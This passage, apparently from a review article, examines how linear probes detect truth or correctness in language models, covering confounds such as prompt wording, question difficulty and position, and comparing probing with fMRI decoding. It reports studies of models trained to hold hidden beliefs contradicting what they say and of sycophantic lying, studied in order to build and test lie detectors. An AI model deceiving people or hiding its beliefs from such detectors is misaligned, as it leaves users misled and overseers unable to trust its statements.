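Farquhar and colleagues also compared three natural ways of wording prompts for a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt simply asked whether an answer was true. The other two also told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and one of them included a fictional professor. The unsupervised methods were more accurate with the added instructions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the differences were less systematic in other models. The instructions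 may have changed how Chinchilla processed the questions, so this result is weaker evidence of a fault in the probes than the Banana experiment. Still, it shows that a researcher's wording can affect how well a model seems to represent the truth.

Retraining the probe for each prompt can also make differences between probes look like effects of the prompts. Jayabahu gave one model 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on ally trials for each. On rival trials, the AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. A single fixed probe, trained with another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For the prompt where the retrained probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986, even though both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between the probes.

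### Difficulty, length and position

A language model answers easy questions correctly more often than hard ones. A probe trained to detect correct answers could therefore succeed by detecting easy questions, much as an fMRI classifier can use the longer reaction times under a harder rule. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only difficulty would have an AUC of 0.77, even though it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

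Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, controlled for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. Lu had four models answer each question eight times, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and chose one of each. In a separate prompt, the model judged whether each answer was correct. Because this judgement usually agrees with the facts, Lu looked at cases where the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

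In these cases, probes trained to distinguish right from wrong answers often gave the wrong answers higher scores. When Lu trained a probe only on correctness in mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, or the reverse, the probe followed the model's own judgement in all eight comparisons. This can happen under the formula above if $u$ is correctness and $v$ is the model's judgement. The main pattern remained after Lu controlled for text length and the probability the model gave its answer.

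The conflict cases came from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and Lu kept only confident judgements, so the result doesn't show that correctness probes are usually wrong. A probe that follows the model's judgement would still predict correctness well on most questions, but it would fail when the model is confidently mistaken, which is when a user would need it most.

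Position in a text can confound a probe, as trial order can in fMRI. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model when inserted into its attempt to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could beat chance by estimating each activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position probably does not explain all of their success.

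### Which truth probes generalize

Recent studies disagree about whether truth probes work on new kinds of data, partly because results vary by model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes transfer between affirmative and negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In response to the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had found, *Truth is universal* presented a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. Negation is therefore not a general obstacle to finding truth in a network's activations.

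Probes generalize less well across tasks than across grammatical forms. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers did not transfer between tasks and that their weights had little in common. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. But these probes did not detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, or what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

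A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on all of them, and the paper concludes that directions exist which track truth across domains. This is right as a description of what the probe can do. But it does not show that the network has a single code for truth. Suppose that truth adds a vector $u_1$ in the first domain and $u_2$ in the second, and that these vectors are at right angles. A probe with weights $u_1+u_2$ works in both domains, because

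$$(u_1+u_2)\cdot u_1=\lVert u_1\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (u_1+u_2)\cdot u_2=\lVert u_2\rVert^2.$$

A probe trained on several domains together can succeed even if the network represents truth separately in each one. A better test is to try the probe on a domain left out of training. Probes trained on some of the five types of truth pass this test on the others.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated the probe's failures from the network's by training new probes on statements altered with typing errors, changed word order, or translation into French or Spanish. A drop in performance therefore could not be explained by a probe having learned the wrong property from the original wording. On simple statements in one Llama model, the AUC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became more unusual for the model. The researchers concluded that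 the model's knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. That may be too strong, because errors in automatic translation or negation could also change some statements' meaning and make their labels wrong.

A probe can also fail because its labels leave out a possibility. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) included statements that were neither true nor false. Probes trained with only two labels often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, and probes trained with a third label did much better.

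The most demanding test of a lie detector is a model with a hidden belief that did not come from its prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and tested 31 other models that were prompted to lie. On the prompted lies, all the detectors, including two activation probes, worked better on more capable models, but the probes did much worse on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the trained models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify their beliefs. The probes' worse results on the trained models suggest that good results on prompted lies partly reflect something about being told to lie, although the trained models could also represent their beliefs in a way that is harder to decode.

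### Where the comparison with fMRI breaks down

Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, without the blur, slow blood response or drifting baseline of fMRI. Running the same input twice under the same settings gives essentially the same numbers. A failure to decode is therefore more informative than in fMRI, where signals from neurons with different preferences can cancel out within a voxel. A probe can still fail because it is too simple or has too little training data.

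Because a network's activations can be measured exactly, a successful probe is less informative than successful fMRI decoding. Suppose that two conditions differ by only 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 activations, and that the activations vary independently of one another across inputs. An ideal linear probe would be 95% accurate (Φ(0.05 × √4,096/2)). In fMRI, noise would hide many such small differences. In a network, a probe can use almost any trace of the input, including wording and punctuation, so researchers have even more reason to match the conditions.

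Researchers who probe neural networks also have better controls than those who decode fMRI data. They can randomize a network's weights or train it on text without grammatical tense, but they can't do the equivalent to a person. Simulated voxels served as a similar control in orientation decoding, but researchers had to assume how V1 neurons respond. For a network, the null model can have the same architecture as the original, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several such models take no more compute than running the network once.

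Researchers can also easily intervene on a network by removing the direction that a probe uses from the activations and checking whether the network's answers change. If they do, the information probably matters, although removing it may have damaged something else. The information may also matter when the answers stay the same, because the network may have a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output because B still carries the input. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A can affect it.

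Interventions can also mislead when researchers put no limit on how they map a hypothesized algorithm onto a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that such methods can produce explanations even for random networks.
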